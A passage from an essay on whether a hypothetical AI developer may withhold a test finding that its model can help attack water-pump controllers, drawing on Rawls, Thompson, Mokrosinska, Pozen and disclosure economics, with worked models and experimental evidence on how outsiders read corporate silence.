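Rawls may not have meant the publicity condition to apply to companies. His subject is the basic structure of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, which profoundly affect people's lives from birth. He warns that principles suited to the basic structure may not work for private associations. Kant's formula has a similar limit, since he presents it as a principle of public law.

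However, Rawls says that publicity and the other constraints hold for the choice of all ethical principles, not just principles of justice. So Dunmore can't escape the publicity condition just by pointing out that Rawls's theory doesn't cover how to run a company.

Dunmore could make a better argument from Rawls's distinction between the rules of an institution and the strategies that people adopt within it. Only the rules have to be public. A bidder at an auction has to follow the published procedure, but she doesn't have to announce how high she will go. Dunmore could say that its policy on publishing test results is also a strategy, pursued within the public rules of company law.

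Rawls also considers rules that only the members of one part of an institution know. He assumes that they may make such rules for themselves if the rules serve generally accepted ends and "others are not adversely affected". Dunmore's rules for reviewing code would easily qualify, but its rule for withholding the pump result would not, because the town is worse off if the model is released before anyone has repaired the controllers. The proviso has to be read narrowly enough to allow ordinary competition, which routinely affects rivals adversely, but on any plausible reading a danger to people's water counts as an adverse effect.

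In a late essay on public reason, Rawls says that principles of political justice don't directly govern the internal life of churches, universities or business firms, so a church doesn't have to elect its bishops. The principles do constrain these associations from outside. No association may violate people's rights as citizens, so a church can't treat heresy as a crime, and its members are always free to leave. If the private sphere is supposed to be exempt from justice, Rawls writes, "then there is no such thing".

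Rawls was thinking mainly of an association's own members, such as believers and wives. The town's residents never joined Dunmore, and they can't escape the risk by resigning, whereas a believer can leave a church. If outside constraints protect the believer, it would be strange for them not to protect the residents.

*The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* also says that public reason doesn't apply to civil society, where associations can argue on whatever grounds they like. So Dunmore can defend its launch with arguments that appeal only to its investors, but this doesn't settle whether it may hide its rule from the people the launch endangers.

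### Risk, power and the law

The most direct reason for extending the condition to a developer is that the developer puts people at risk without their agreement. The town's residents couldn't have agreed to Dunmore's release, because they don't know about the danger. Nobody chooses their society either, so Rawls asks which terms people would accept if they were free and equal. One can ask the same about Dunmore. Someone who didn't know whether she would own its shares or drink the town's water could accept a rule that keeps instructions away from attackers, but it is hard to see her accepting one that protects a launch date.

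Dunmore also has some of the power of a government. It decides how much danger other people will live with, and they can't vote it out. The legislators who could restrain it depend on it for the facts. The comparison is limited, because Dunmore can't tax or imprison anyone. But its power over other people is a reason to ask for publicity in the decisions where it has that power, including the release of dangerous models but not its hiring or choice of office.

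Trade secrecy is the most obvious objection, since a rival would want the design of Dunmore's test rig. This is a good reason to withhold the design but not the rule, because the rule doesn't reveal how the rig works. The objection is more serious at the level of beliefs and methods, where outsiders need to know how Dunmore tests its models. Dunmore would have to describe its tests well enough for people to judge them without revealing how to build them, which may not always be possible.

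A stronger objection is that a company does enough if it obeys the law. Citizens decide through their legislature what developers must disclose, so a developer that complies with disclosure laws has done what the public asked of it. This fits Rawls's view that the basic structure sets limits and associations are free within them.

Dunmore could adapt an argument about governments by the political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska. Her article *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) considers whether access to government information is a human right. One reason to think so is that people need certain information to make their own choices in their circumstances. That would seem to cover a danger to the water supply no matter who knows about it. But people disagree about what information they need, so the article leaves it to legislation to define the right. In deciding what people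 may find out, the legislature also decides what can stay secret. By this reasoning, the town would have a right to know about the pumps only if the law says so.

This argument depends on how well informed the legislature was. Dunmore can hardly treat the lack of a legal duty as the public's considered decision while it withholds a result that bears on the testing bill. The argument would be much stronger if lawmakers had known that developers find such results and then chosen not to require a notice.

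### Privacy and accountability

Dunmore might also claim that its test results are its own business. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, takes this kind of claim seriously. She starts with the legal scholar Alan Westin's 1967 argument that groups, including corporations, have a right to privacy just as individuals do. Privacy protects a group's ability to form its own aims and act on them without outside manipulation. In one of her examples, a newspaper describes a society's secret rituals without naming any members, so the society loses its privacy although no single member does. She also cites a scholar who saw trade secret law as implicitly recognizing group privacy.

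A right to privacy puts other people under a duty not to pry, because private matters are by definition no legitimate concern of theirs. Mokrosinska argues that governments can't have this right against their own citizens, since they act on the citizens' behalf and owe them an account of what they do. She compares them to a stockbroker, who may use her own judgement in managing a client's money but can't lose it all and then say that it was her private business. This limit depends on the relationship, so a state might still have a right to privacy against other states, because it isn't accountable to them.

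Mokrosinska nevertheless holds that governments can keep secrets. Citizens authorise a democratic government to make decisions within known limits and by known procedures. They don't have to approve each decision separately, so they can authorise some without knowing what they are. But this covers only shallow secrets, since citizens can't call officials to account for a deep one. Mokrosinska allows that necessity may have justified a deep secret such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, but says it was still undemocratic.

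A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models, seems at first to fall on the private side of this division. Dunmore works for its shareholders and owes them an account, but the town never hired it. If accountability comes only from acting on someone's behalf, Dunmore owes the town no account.

But that can't be right, because it would mean that a broker who loses a client's savings owes her an explanation, while a stranger who gambles them away without asking owes her none. Acting for someone is one way of becoming accountable to them, and endangering them looks like another. A man who stores explosives in his cellar isn't his neighbours' agent, but the explosives are plainly their concern, even though his books and visitors are still private. Mokrosinska doesn't discuss AI developers or make this argument, but she suggests, with the Mafia in mind, that a group may have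 a right to privacy only if it acts permissibly. Dunmore can't settle the dispute by claiming privacy, because the dispute is about whether it may expose a town to a danger without telling the residents.

A developer is therefore private in some relationships and accountable in others. Dunmore can keep its test rig secret from rivals, and its salaries and research plans secret from nearly everyone. But it can't use privacy as a reason to keep the town from knowing about a danger that its own release creates. It also lacks the government's right to secrecy, which comes from citizens who authorised the government under known rules, because nobody has authorised Dunmore. The hazard is still a reason to withhold the method of attack, but it isn't obviously a reason to withhold the rule Dunmore uses to decide what to keep secret.

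Dunmore could fall back on the more modest claim that it is free to keep quiet. Mokrosinska illustrates this kind of freedom with a man who hides a letter. He may hide it if he has no duty to show it to anyone, but other people may look for it. With only this freedom, Dunmore couldn't complain if journalists, researchers or legislators tried to discover its findings. The town's engineers would also be free to ask about the pumps, if they had any reason to suspect a problem.

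## Thompson's requirement that secrecy be openly decided

If Dunmore had to admit that it was withholding something, the town's engineers would have a reason to ask about the pumps. Thompson (1999) argued in *Democratic Secrecy* that democratic governments owe their citizens such an admission and a defence of the secrecy.

Thompson starts from a conflict within democracy. Citizens can't hold officials to account unless they know what the officials are doing and why, but they also want some things done that work only in secret. An informer in a criminal gang is useless once the gang knows about him, so police who told the public everything couldn't do what the public had asked of them. This helps explain why, according to *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Thompson holds that some of the best reasons for secrecy are also reasons for openness.

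The police can't ask citizens to vote on placing an informer in a particular gang, because the gang would hear about the vote. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) quotes Thompson's description of policies that people can't evaluate because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process".

Asking the public about a secret plan ruins the plan, so officials never learn whether the public would have approved of it. Thompson compares this problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The comparison fits an explanation often given in popular accounts, that measuring a particle disturbs it. The principle itself is a different claim, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum. Pozen concludes that people who keep secrets can never be completely sure that their decisions would survive publicity. Dunmore has the same difficulty,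 because an attacker could attend a town meeting about whether to withhold information about the attack on the pumps.

### Less secrecy, or secrecy with a public defence

One way to ease the dilemma is to make secrecy temporary. Most states either set a time limit on classification or review classified documents periodically. Citizens can then investigate an old policy and blame the people responsible, but Mokrosinska notes that they have little opportunity to put anything right. If Dunmore published its transcripts after the utilities had repaired the controllers, the town could judge whether the secrecy had been reasonable. But if somebody had already used the model to shut off the water, that judgment would come too late to prevent the harm.

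Secrecy can also be partial. Chinen observes that governments don't need to protect all their intelligence sources and methods equally, partly because people already know about some of them. Dunmore could publish how often its model succeeded in attacking industrial controllers and withhold the steps in the attacks. But Dunmore would choose which part to publish, and it might choose the part that makes it look careful.

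Under both remedies, someone must still decide when a secret should end or how much of it to reveal. Thompson's remaining remedy is to make that decision public. He calls it "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". The first order is the secret policy, and the second is the decision to keep it secret. As Mokrosinska describes the requirement, officials admit that they are using secrecy, explain it by reference to general policies, and disclose how they adopt and pursue secret policies. A government could tell citizens that it runs secret programmes against terrorism, and explain the rules for classifying them, without describing any of the programmes.

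This avoids the Heisenberg problem because the public can discuss a general question without revealing a particular plan. Pozen describes three stages. At Time One, people decide what kinds of secret they will allow. At Time Two, officials keep secrets of those kinds, and people may not know whether they would approve of each one. At Time Three, people learn what the secrets were and judge them. If officials apply the authority faithfully and people can review what they did, Pozen thinks the arrangement is a success for democracy and not just a concession to practical need.

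*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* lists necessity as Thompson's other condition for justified secrecy. The two conditions work together because officials who have to defend a secret in public will face people who doubt it is necessary.

### A defence that someone can answer

Kant's test is much weaker than Thompson's requirement, because Dunmore's insiders only imagine the public and so consider only the objections they think of themselves. Under Thompson's requirement, a real pump operator would have the chance to point out that replacing the faulty part takes four days, so Dunmore could brief the utilities and still launch on time. Posting a rule on a website would not meet the requirement, because officials also have to defend their use of secrecy to people who can challenge it.

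Once someone gives a reason in public, other people can use it against them. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation that Thompson supervised, gives an example from the 2016 American election. The director of the FBI published records of its investigation of Hillary Clinton, saying that people deserved the details in a case of such intense public interest. Weeks later Senator Elizabeth Warren cited his standard in a letter asking for the records that would explain why the FBI had recommended no prosecutions over the 2008 financial crisis. Bruno takes the episode to show how unstable appeals to transparency are, but Warren could hardly have written that letter if the director had published the Clinton records without giving a reason. Likewise, if Dunmore says that it withholds attacks only until defences exist, a utility that has installed the defences can ask for the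 transcripts.

The duty to disclose that a secret exists has to fall on whoever keeps it, because information requests and lawsuits both depend on outsiders already having some idea that it exists. The US Freedom of Information Act, for example, requires people to describe the records they want, and, as Pozen points out, people can't describe a record they have no idea exists.

### Particular and general secrets

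In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Gutmann and Thompson say that a government may keep particular secrets, about such things as identifiable sources and targets, but not general secrets about its larger plans and goals. So the police can hide an informer's name, but not the fact that they use informers.

Pozen thinks George W. Bush's administration kept general secrets in its campaign against terrorism. It hid its views that the Geneva Conventions didn't prevent the CIA from holding and interrogating unacknowledged prisoners in secret prisons, and that the federal law against torture didn't bind the president in wartime. The Washington Post revealed the prisons in late 2005, perhaps four years after the CIA had set them up. The legal opinion on torture leaked nearly two years after government lawyers had issued it. A prison's location or its prisoners' identities might count as particular secrets,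 but the president's view of what the law allowed him to do was a matter of general policy, and the public could have debated it without knowing any prisoner's name.

To prevent secrets of this kind, Pozen proposes second-order disclosure requirements, which are laws that make the executive reveal the types of activity it has undertaken, its reasons, and the processes and legal authority it relied on, but not the specific content. He finds several examples in other scholars' proposals, though they didn't use his term. Neal Katyal wanted the president to notify Congress of any decision that a particular treaty doesn't apply to a particular conflict. Heidi Kitrosser wanted a notice in the government's official journal whenever the president changes or waives a published executive order. Dawn Johnsen and Trevor Morrison wanted the attorney general to tell Congress whenever he relies on the avoidance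 canon, which means reading a statute in a way that avoids doubts about whether it is constitutional. Pozen notes that an attorney general might secretly use the same canon to get out of the reporting law.

A law can also require fuller disclosure to one audience than to another. In 2008 Congress required the attorney general to give four of its committees the important decisions of the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. When Pozen was writing, the public was guaranteed only aggregate statistics. Pozen also suggests copying Sweden, where departments list their actionable documents in an official register. A department can still refuse to release a listed document, but it can't easily conceal that the document exists.

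Legislators who write disclosure laws of this kind can't foresee everything that will matter, and very detailed requirements would overwhelm them with reports. The reports also tend to arrive after the fact. Pozen therefore wants to add consultation, in which officials explain and defend their plans to outsiders who can still influence those plans. Officials might also break a disclosure law without outsiders ever finding out, but the law still discourages concealment by making it illegal.

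### What Dunmore would have to make public

To meet Thompson's requirement, Dunmore would have to publish its rule for withholding attack details before it tested anything, along with the name of the person or committee that applies the rule and the point at which the secrecy ends. It would also have to say whether it would sell a model while a known attack still works. That is a general plan, and I expect most towns would care about it much more than about the transcripts. Dunmore would need to announce all this early enough for the utilities and the legislature to object.

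It is less clear what Dunmore would have to say when its testers find the attack on the pumps. Governments tell the public their rules for classifying documents, but don't announce every document they classify. On that model, Dunmore could publish its rule and then say nothing about the pumps. But most of the proposals that Pozen collects require a separate disclosure each time an official takes a certain kind of step. They suit Dunmore better, because nobody can challenge its use of the rule without knowing that it has used it, and because the decision to withhold this result is tied to a release three weeks away. Dunmore should therefore announce before the release that it has used the rule, and defend doing so. The brand of controller and the method of attack are particulars, so they can stay secret.

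After the utilities had made their repairs, Dunmore would publish the parts of the transcripts that could no longer help an attacker. It should also publish a record of how it decided to withhold them. The town might conclude that Dunmore had judged fairly if the minutes showed that the committee had spent an hour discussing attackers. If the committee had spent that hour on the share sale instead, people would know to give Dunmore's next announcement less weight.

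### Accepting a rule without accepting its use

People who agree to a general rule haven't agreed to everything officials do under it. Mokrosinska cites an earlier book in which Thompson admits that people who judge a general policy often miss what is controversial about a particular application.

Pozen's idea of effective notice is a partial answer. Americans expect their government to use undercover agents against foreign terrorists and to classify the files that identify those agents, so their acceptance of the rule covers those files. Their acceptance gives much weaker support to a secret that would have astonished them, such as the wartime radiation experiments. A resident who agreed that Dunmore should withhold attack details probably imagined a dangerous document in a safe, not a product on sale that could explain the attack to a customer. Dunmore could fairly cite her agreement as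 support for keeping the transcripts secret, but not for releasing the model.

There is also a limit to what people can agree to in advance. Pozen compares a vote to let the president keep deep secrets to a vote to give up the right to vote. If Dunmore's rule allowed it to withhold anything without saying so, the town's acceptance would be worth very little, because the residents would have no idea what they were accepting.

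Governments try to cover the remaining gap with oversight committees, which can see the content of a secret while there is still time to act. Mokrosinska discusses two familiar problems with these committees. They usually depend on the secret-keepers for information, and they meet in private, so they need oversight themselves. The remedies she considers include adding members of opposition parties and giving the committees the power to demand evidence. In Germany, the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the intelligence oversight body. A committee still can't make people's agreement to a rule count as agreement to a particular use of it, but it can ask whether that use would surprise the people who accepted the rule.

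Another objection is that nobody can say where particular secrets end and general ones begin. If Dunmore withholds its results on water systems as a group, for example, it is unclear whether that secret is particular or general. Pozen concedes that a principled line may be hard to draw in some cases, but replies that any attempt to draw one would reduce deep secrecy. He seems too relaxed about this, since the secret-keeper will usually draw the line.

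Thompson's opening dilemma suggests a better way to sort the cases. In that dilemma, secrecy is excusable where open discussion would defeat something citizens want done, so the test for each fact is whether revealing it would do that. Naming the brand of controller would help attackers, which the town doesn't want. Revealing that Dunmore tests for attacks on infrastructure would not noticeably help attackers. The word "water" is a hard case because it would help both engineers and attackers, and Dunmore should have to argue for leaving it out.

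Thompson's requirement won't settle every case. Chinen thinks democratic principles give only rough guidance about when to protect intelligence sources, and mentions the Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before the attack on Pearl Harbor. They couldn't have revealed, even in general terms, that they were reading the messages, because Japan would have changed the codes.

### Whether authority already includes a right to secrecy

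Mokrosinska thinks that Thompson is trying to solve a problem that doesn't exist. In her reading, he believes that people can't authorise policies they don't know about or hold anyone accountable for them. She denies that secrecy prevents people from authorising a policy.

Her argument depends on the idea that political authority is content-independent, a term she traces to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A law binds people because the right body made it in the right way, whatever they think of what it requires. This is much of the point of having a government, because people who disagree about justice still need a single set of rules, and they wouldn't get one if each person obeyed only the laws they thought were good. If the content of a decision is irrelevant to whether citizens have authorised it, so is their knowledge of that content. The government therefore doesn't need their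 consent to a particular secret, so it doesn't matter that asking for consent would reveal the secret.

One obvious objection is that an order can't guide people who haven't heard of it. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that whatever can't communicate with people can't have authority over them. Mokrosinska replies that a secret intelligence programme is meant to guide intelligence officers, who know about it. The restriction on access, however, is meant to stop citizens from looking for the information. Stamping a file "classified" communicates this to them. When a secret is deep, citizens don't know that the restriction exists, so it has no authority over them. This gives her a reason, besides the lack of accountability, to limit the right to shallow secrets.

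In practice, Mokrosinska therefore differs from Thompson less than it first appears. She calls second-order publicity redundant as a source of authority, but she still thinks it helps with accountability, and her theory requires governments to let people know that a secret exists. Thompson also wants officials to defend the secrecy, and I think his argument is stronger on this point. On Mokrosinska's own account, citizens authorise secrecy only within limits, so they need some way to find out whether officials are staying within them. Hearing the officials' reasons is one of the few ways available while the content is still secret.

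She has since rejected necessity as another possible source of authority for secrecy, in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), an essay for the Blog of the APA. Officials often say that secrecy is necessary, but if accountability gave way whenever a threat reached a certain threshold, each new kind of threat might seem to require a lower threshold. Her example is the British government's use of a veto meant for exceptional circumstances to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner remarked that requests for the most significant minutes would, by definition, always look exceptional.

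Mokrosinska concludes that necessity can't give a government authority to keep secrets in violation of its basic principles. At most, the community might later find that, all things considered, it has no reason to regret what officials did. She calls this vindication, a term she takes from David Owen, and it doesn't justify the act. A company that promised to announce what it withheld "except where secrecy is necessary" would have the same problem as the British veto, because the people about to launch can make almost any launch look exceptional.

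### What a company lacks

Dunmore can't use Mokrosinska's argument. Mokrosinska thinks a right to secrecy has to come from a relationship, and she extends her example of the hidden letter to show this. In the extended version, the letter contains plans for a woman's birthday party, and she has asked the man to keep them from her because she enjoys surprises. He then has a right to hide the letter, and she has a duty not to read it. The town has never asked Dunmore to keep anything from it. Publicity can be redundant as a source of authority only for someone who already has authority, so on Mokrosinska's argument Dunmore needs publicity more than a government does.

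A company also has no equivalent of Time One. It can publish a rule and invite comments, but the town has no vote on the rule. Although Dunmore can bind its staff by contract, it can't oblige the town's engineers to leave a finding alone by marking it "classified".

Bruno argues that duties of transparency bind private as well as public actors, and derives them from representation, liberty and equality. Companies may therefore have such duties even though Thompson's requirement was meant to reconcile secrecy with an authority they don't have. Representation gives little support for a duty here, because Dunmore doesn't represent the town. Liberty seems to give more, since the residents can't protect themselves from a danger they have never heard of.

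I think half of Thompson's argument applies to Dunmore. The town's residents have a claim to hold Dunmore accountable for endangering them, and to do that they need to know that it is withholding something and why. But even an exemplary notice wouldn't mean that the residents had authorised the secrecy, as voters can authorise a government's. A legislature could provide part of that authorisation by deciding which findings developers may withhold and requiring them to announce each time they withhold one. Dunmore would then be applying a rule made by legislators, whom the residents could vote against.

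## What outsiders can infer from silence and from a notice

If a legislature made developers announce each withholding, the town would still have to work out what it could infer about the model from each announcement. Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, usually for sellers and investors. They ask what a buyer should conclude when a seller could easily prove something and chooses not to.

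### When outsiders know that a result exists

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. He can say as little as he likes, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

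Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can show or conceal data about his product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is therefore to reveal everything. Economists call this process unravelling.

Suppose that each AI developer has a model with a safety score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely. Every firm has tested its model, everyone knows this, and a firm can hide its score but can't fake it. If all the firms stayed silent, outsiders would expect a score of 0.5 from each, so any firm above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those firms had published, the silent ones would average 0.25, so any of them above 0.25 would gain by publishing too. The same reasoning repeats until every firm with a score above zero would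 gain by publishing.

If developers behaved like this, the legislature would need a law against lying but hardly any law requiring disclosure. However, the argument works only if outsiders know what the firm knows. Milgrom points out that in his model the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Nobody outside Dunmore can verify such a statement, since only eleven people know about the pumps.

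### Hiding among firms that have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold news that would change their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. In this report's terms, they have a reaction reason but no commercial one. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether the managers have any news, so a firm with a bad result can look the same as a firm with no result.

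Suppose that a firm holds a result with probability p, and that a firm without one can't prove it. Firms publish scores above some cut-off t and hide the rest. The silent firms are then a mixture. A share 1−p of all firms have no result, and outsiders expect these to average 0.5. A further share p·t have a result below the cut-off, and these average t/2. The average score among silent firms is therefore

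[(1−p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1−p) + p·t].

A firm whose score is exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this average has to equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

p·t²/2 + (1−p)·t − (1−p)/2 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is t = √(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p)).

| Chance that a firm holds a result (p) | Cut-off (t) | Share of all firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms hiding a low score |
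|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | none | none |

When p is 0.5, a firm can hide any score below about 0.41. When p is 0.9, outsiders are much more suspicious of silence, and the cut-off falls to about 0.24. When p is 1, the cut-off is zero, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. Smith proves more generally, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, that the cut-off always lies below the average score and rises as firms become more likely to have no result.

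The first row is the closest to a deep secret. If outsiders think there is only a one-in-ten chance that Dunmore has tested its model on water pumps, Dunmore can hide almost any below-average result and they will still expect the model to score about 0.49. This is true even if they know that Dunmore tests its models in general.

Silence can become more damaging to Dunmore even if only some outsiders know about the test. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, each investor has some chance of finding out whether the firm has received information. As that chance rises, the firm's cut-off for withholding falls, so it discloses more. If a few engineers learn that Dunmore bought a set of pump controllers, this should already put some pressure on it to disclose.

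### A notice whose reason nobody can check

Suppose the legislature requires every developer to say whether it holds a result on infrastructure attacks. A firm can then no longer pretend that it never ran the test. If every result were safe to publish, this rule alone would lower the cut-off to zero, because outsiders would assume the worst about any firm that admitted having a result but withheld it.

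But some results aren't safe to publish. Suppose a share h of firms have to withhold theirs for hazard reasons, whatever the score, and outsiders can't tell which firms these are. Their scores average 0.5 and they can't prove that they are honest, so a firm with a bad score can hide among them, as it could among firms without a result. The same equation therefore holds with p = 1−h. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, show that this equivalence is general. In their model, each firm privately learns what disclosure would cost it, and Dye's model is the special case in which that cost is either zero or infinite.

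A firm's claim that its results are too dangerous to publish is weaker evidence of danger when dangerous results are rare. If a tenth of firms have dangerous results, the cut-off is again 0.24. About 32% of firms announce that they are withholding something, although only 10% need to, so more than two thirds of the notices conceal a low score that the firm could have published safely. If only one firm in a hundred has a dangerous result, far fewer firms hide anything, but nine out of ten notices come from firms that wrongly claim publishing would help attackers.

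This also hurts honest firms. When h is 0.1, the firms that have to withhold have an average score of 0.5, but outsiders can't distinguish them from other firms that withhold, so they expect a score of about 0.24 from any of them. A developer whose reason for withholding is a real hazard should therefore want someone to check that reason.

Even an imperfect check reduces concealment. Suppose someone with access to the results exposes half of the false claims without publishing the scores. Outsiders then know that an exposed firm's score was below the cut-off, and expect that score to be half the cut-off on average. With h still at 0.1, the cut-off falls from 0.24 to about 0.21, and the share of all firms that hide a low score without being exposed falls from 22% to 9%. Outsiders can expect a score of about 0.31 from a firm that withholds and isn't exposed. If the check caught every false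 claim, they could expect 0.5.

A firm that announces it is withholding something can't pass for one that has no result. Stating a reason adds little by itself, because a firm with an embarrassing score will give the same reason as a firm with a dangerous one. But the reason gives a reviewer a specific claim to examine, and the reviewer's check distinguishes the two firms.

American securities law sometimes requires something like a notice already. Smith mentions a regulation that requires companies to reveal that certain technologies exist but lets them withhold the specifics, and he notes that companies often redact the contracts they have to file. Investors who see a redaction know that the company has the information. Smith thinks the cost of disclosure better explains silence in such cases, for example because a competitor would use what it learned.

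A commercial reason of this kind leads firms to hide results even when there are no hazards and everyone knows that each firm has a result. If publishing costs a firm c, measured on the same scale as safety, a firm at the cut-off score t gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. The two are equal when t = 2c, so with a cost of 0.1, firms hide every score below 0.2. Bertomeu and colleagues also give a formula that combines a fixed cost with Dye's uncertainty. With a cost of 0.1 and a tenth of results too dangerous to publish, the cut-off rises to about 0.35.

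### Where the model departs from Dunmore's case

How far the model applies to real developers depends on several of its assumptions. One is that a hazard is unrelated to safety, but Dunmore's result is dangerous to publish because its AI model can help with an attack. If the dangerous results averaged 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the other results were still spread evenly, a hazard share of 0.1 would give a cut-off of about 0.15. Firms with ordinary bad scores would have less reason to pass for firms with dangerous ones. An honest notice would also be bad news about the AI model, so Dunmore might have a reaction reason to avoid giving it even though its hazard reason was sound.

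Outsiders in the model also know how common hazards are. Nobody outside the AI companies knows this about AI, and the companies benefit from making hazards look common. If outsiders believe that a quarter of results are too dangerous to publish, when the true share is a tenth, firms can hide every score below a third.

In the model, firms have already run their tests. But a rule that makes firms announce what they hold could lead some to test less, because a firm that hasn't looked can truthfully say it holds nothing. Testing less would appeal to a firm that expected bad news or disliked taking chances. The rule would need to come with a requirement to test, or at least to say which tests the firm has not run.

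Firms in the model care only about how safe they look at the time. Smith observes that real managers often disclose bad news, possibly because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for disclosing it late. Bertomeu and colleagues found many negative surprises in a sample of companies' earnings forecasts, although the classical models rule these out. They attribute this to disclosure costs that vary between firms in ways outsiders can't see. A developer that expects to be sued if someone attacks the pumps may announce a result that the model predicts it would hide.

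The assumption that firms can't fake a score also protects outsiders less than it seems to, because a firm with many true results can choose which ones to report. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this in the laboratory with senders who chose which verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool. Their results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions and suggested that selection was a bigger problem than outright concealment. A safety report with nine good results may therefore deserve as much suspicion as one that discloses nothing, especially if the developer chose which results to include.

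### Whether people are suspicious enough

All these calculations assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption with a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to reveal it to another player, the receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders couldn't lie about the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

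If everyone reasoned as Milgrom's buyer does, receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender was silent, and senders would reveal every number above 1. In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. They withheld more when they expected receivers to guess high, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly learned how their guesses had turned out.

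The receivers in this experiment knew that the sender had seen a number and was choosing not to show it. They were in the same position as a town that has received a notice, and many were still too trusting. This is some evidence that telling residents that Dunmore is withholding a result won't make them worried enough about the result.

Suppose there are no hazards and everyone knows that every firm has a result. Suppose also that half the readers assume a silent firm is average, while the other half infer that its score is below the cut-off for disclosure. A firm that cares about readers' average opinion will then hide any score below one third. If all readers made that inference, the firm would hide nothing.

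Other experiments have produced the same pattern. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, report that when receivers care about a single attribute, senders frequently withhold unfavourable information and receivers remain too optimistic about what they haven't seen. They add that in many real settings several attributes matter. This is true of Dunmore's model, which could be safe around power grids but dangerous around water pumps.

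*When Public Signals Backfire*, a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, examines what happens when receivers see a public signal that is correlated with the sender's private information. In a laboratory experiment, senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, and receivers who saw no disclosure moved their guesses towards the signal. Receivers could end up less well informed than if there had been no signal, and the loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable. Dunmore might benefit in this way from a high score on a public safety benchmark, which would make its silence about the pumps look harmless.

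In these experiments, people guess numbers, and legislators, reporters and rival developers have more practice at reading company statements. But Jin and colleagues found that people needed repeated feedback to become suspicious enough, and a town may face this kind of decision only once. If developers published old results after the danger had passed, readers could at least learn how often developers had claimed a hazard when the withheld result was merely embarrassing.

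### Whether giving reasons in public improves conduct

Thompson requires a public defence of secrecy as well as a notice. Having to defend a decision might improve it, and the political theorist Jon Elster calls his argument for this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Gosseries and Parr, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divide the argument into two steps.

People speaking in public can't easily appeal to their own interests, because the audience would be shocked, so they look for impartial arguments that support what they want. If they later drop such an argument because it no longer suits them, they look opportunistic. They may even come to believe it, since it is uncomfortable to keep saying one thing and thinking another. If Dunmore says publicly that it withholds only what would help attackers, it will find it awkward to withhold a forecast of job losses a month later. After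 a few years, its staff may sincerely think that forecasts ought to be published.

Elster admits that publicity doesn't remove base motives and only leads people to hide them, which makes their stated reasons harder to learn from. If no company can decently say that it is protecting its share price, they will all mention attackers. In the model, this is how companies hide bad scores among dangerous ones. Dunmore still commits itself, by giving a reason, to a claim that the transcripts may later contradict.

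Research on how people talk in private and in public gives mixed support to Elster. The political scientist Daniel Naurin studied industry lobbyists in the European Union and found that they already appealed to the public interest in private, and that speaking in public tended to increase their appeals to self-interest. He also cites work by Nina Eliasoph on activists, who talked about justice and the common good in private but used more self-regarding arguments in public. According to another study he discusses, by Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer, some little-known European Union committees deliberate in a public-spirited way.

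These findings are a reason not to assume that Dunmore's committee would reason better with an audience. But it would be rash to apply them directly to AI companies, and Gosseries and Parr advise caution about extrapolating from them at all. Lobbyists may talk about their members' interests in public partly because the members are listening. Dunmore's investors would also read its notices, so Dunmore might write them as much to reassure investors as to inform the town.

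Publicity can also make people less willing to disagree. In a study of whether central banks should release the minutes of their board meetings, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that when deliberations are public, experts with careers to protect are less likely to dissent, particularly from a highly regarded colleague who has already spoken. A junior tester at Dunmore who thinks the utilities should hear about the pumps may well keep quiet if the head of research has said otherwise and the minutes will name them both.

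The American Constitutional Convention of 1787 met in secret. James Madison thought that if its members had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt bound to hold their positions for the sake of consistency. So the pressure for consistency that Elster hopes will improve people can also stop them from changing their minds. Simone Chambers adds that speakers in public tend to offer shallow or manipulative reasons that will please a wide audience. A company's statement that "we take security seriously" would be an example.

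John Stuart Mill made a more modest claim for publicity than Elster did. He thought that just having to account for their conduct gives people a strong incentive to act in ways they can decently justify. This can work without improving anyone's motives or arguments, as long as some options are too embarrassing to defend. For Dunmore, launching the model without telling the utilities anything might be one of those options.

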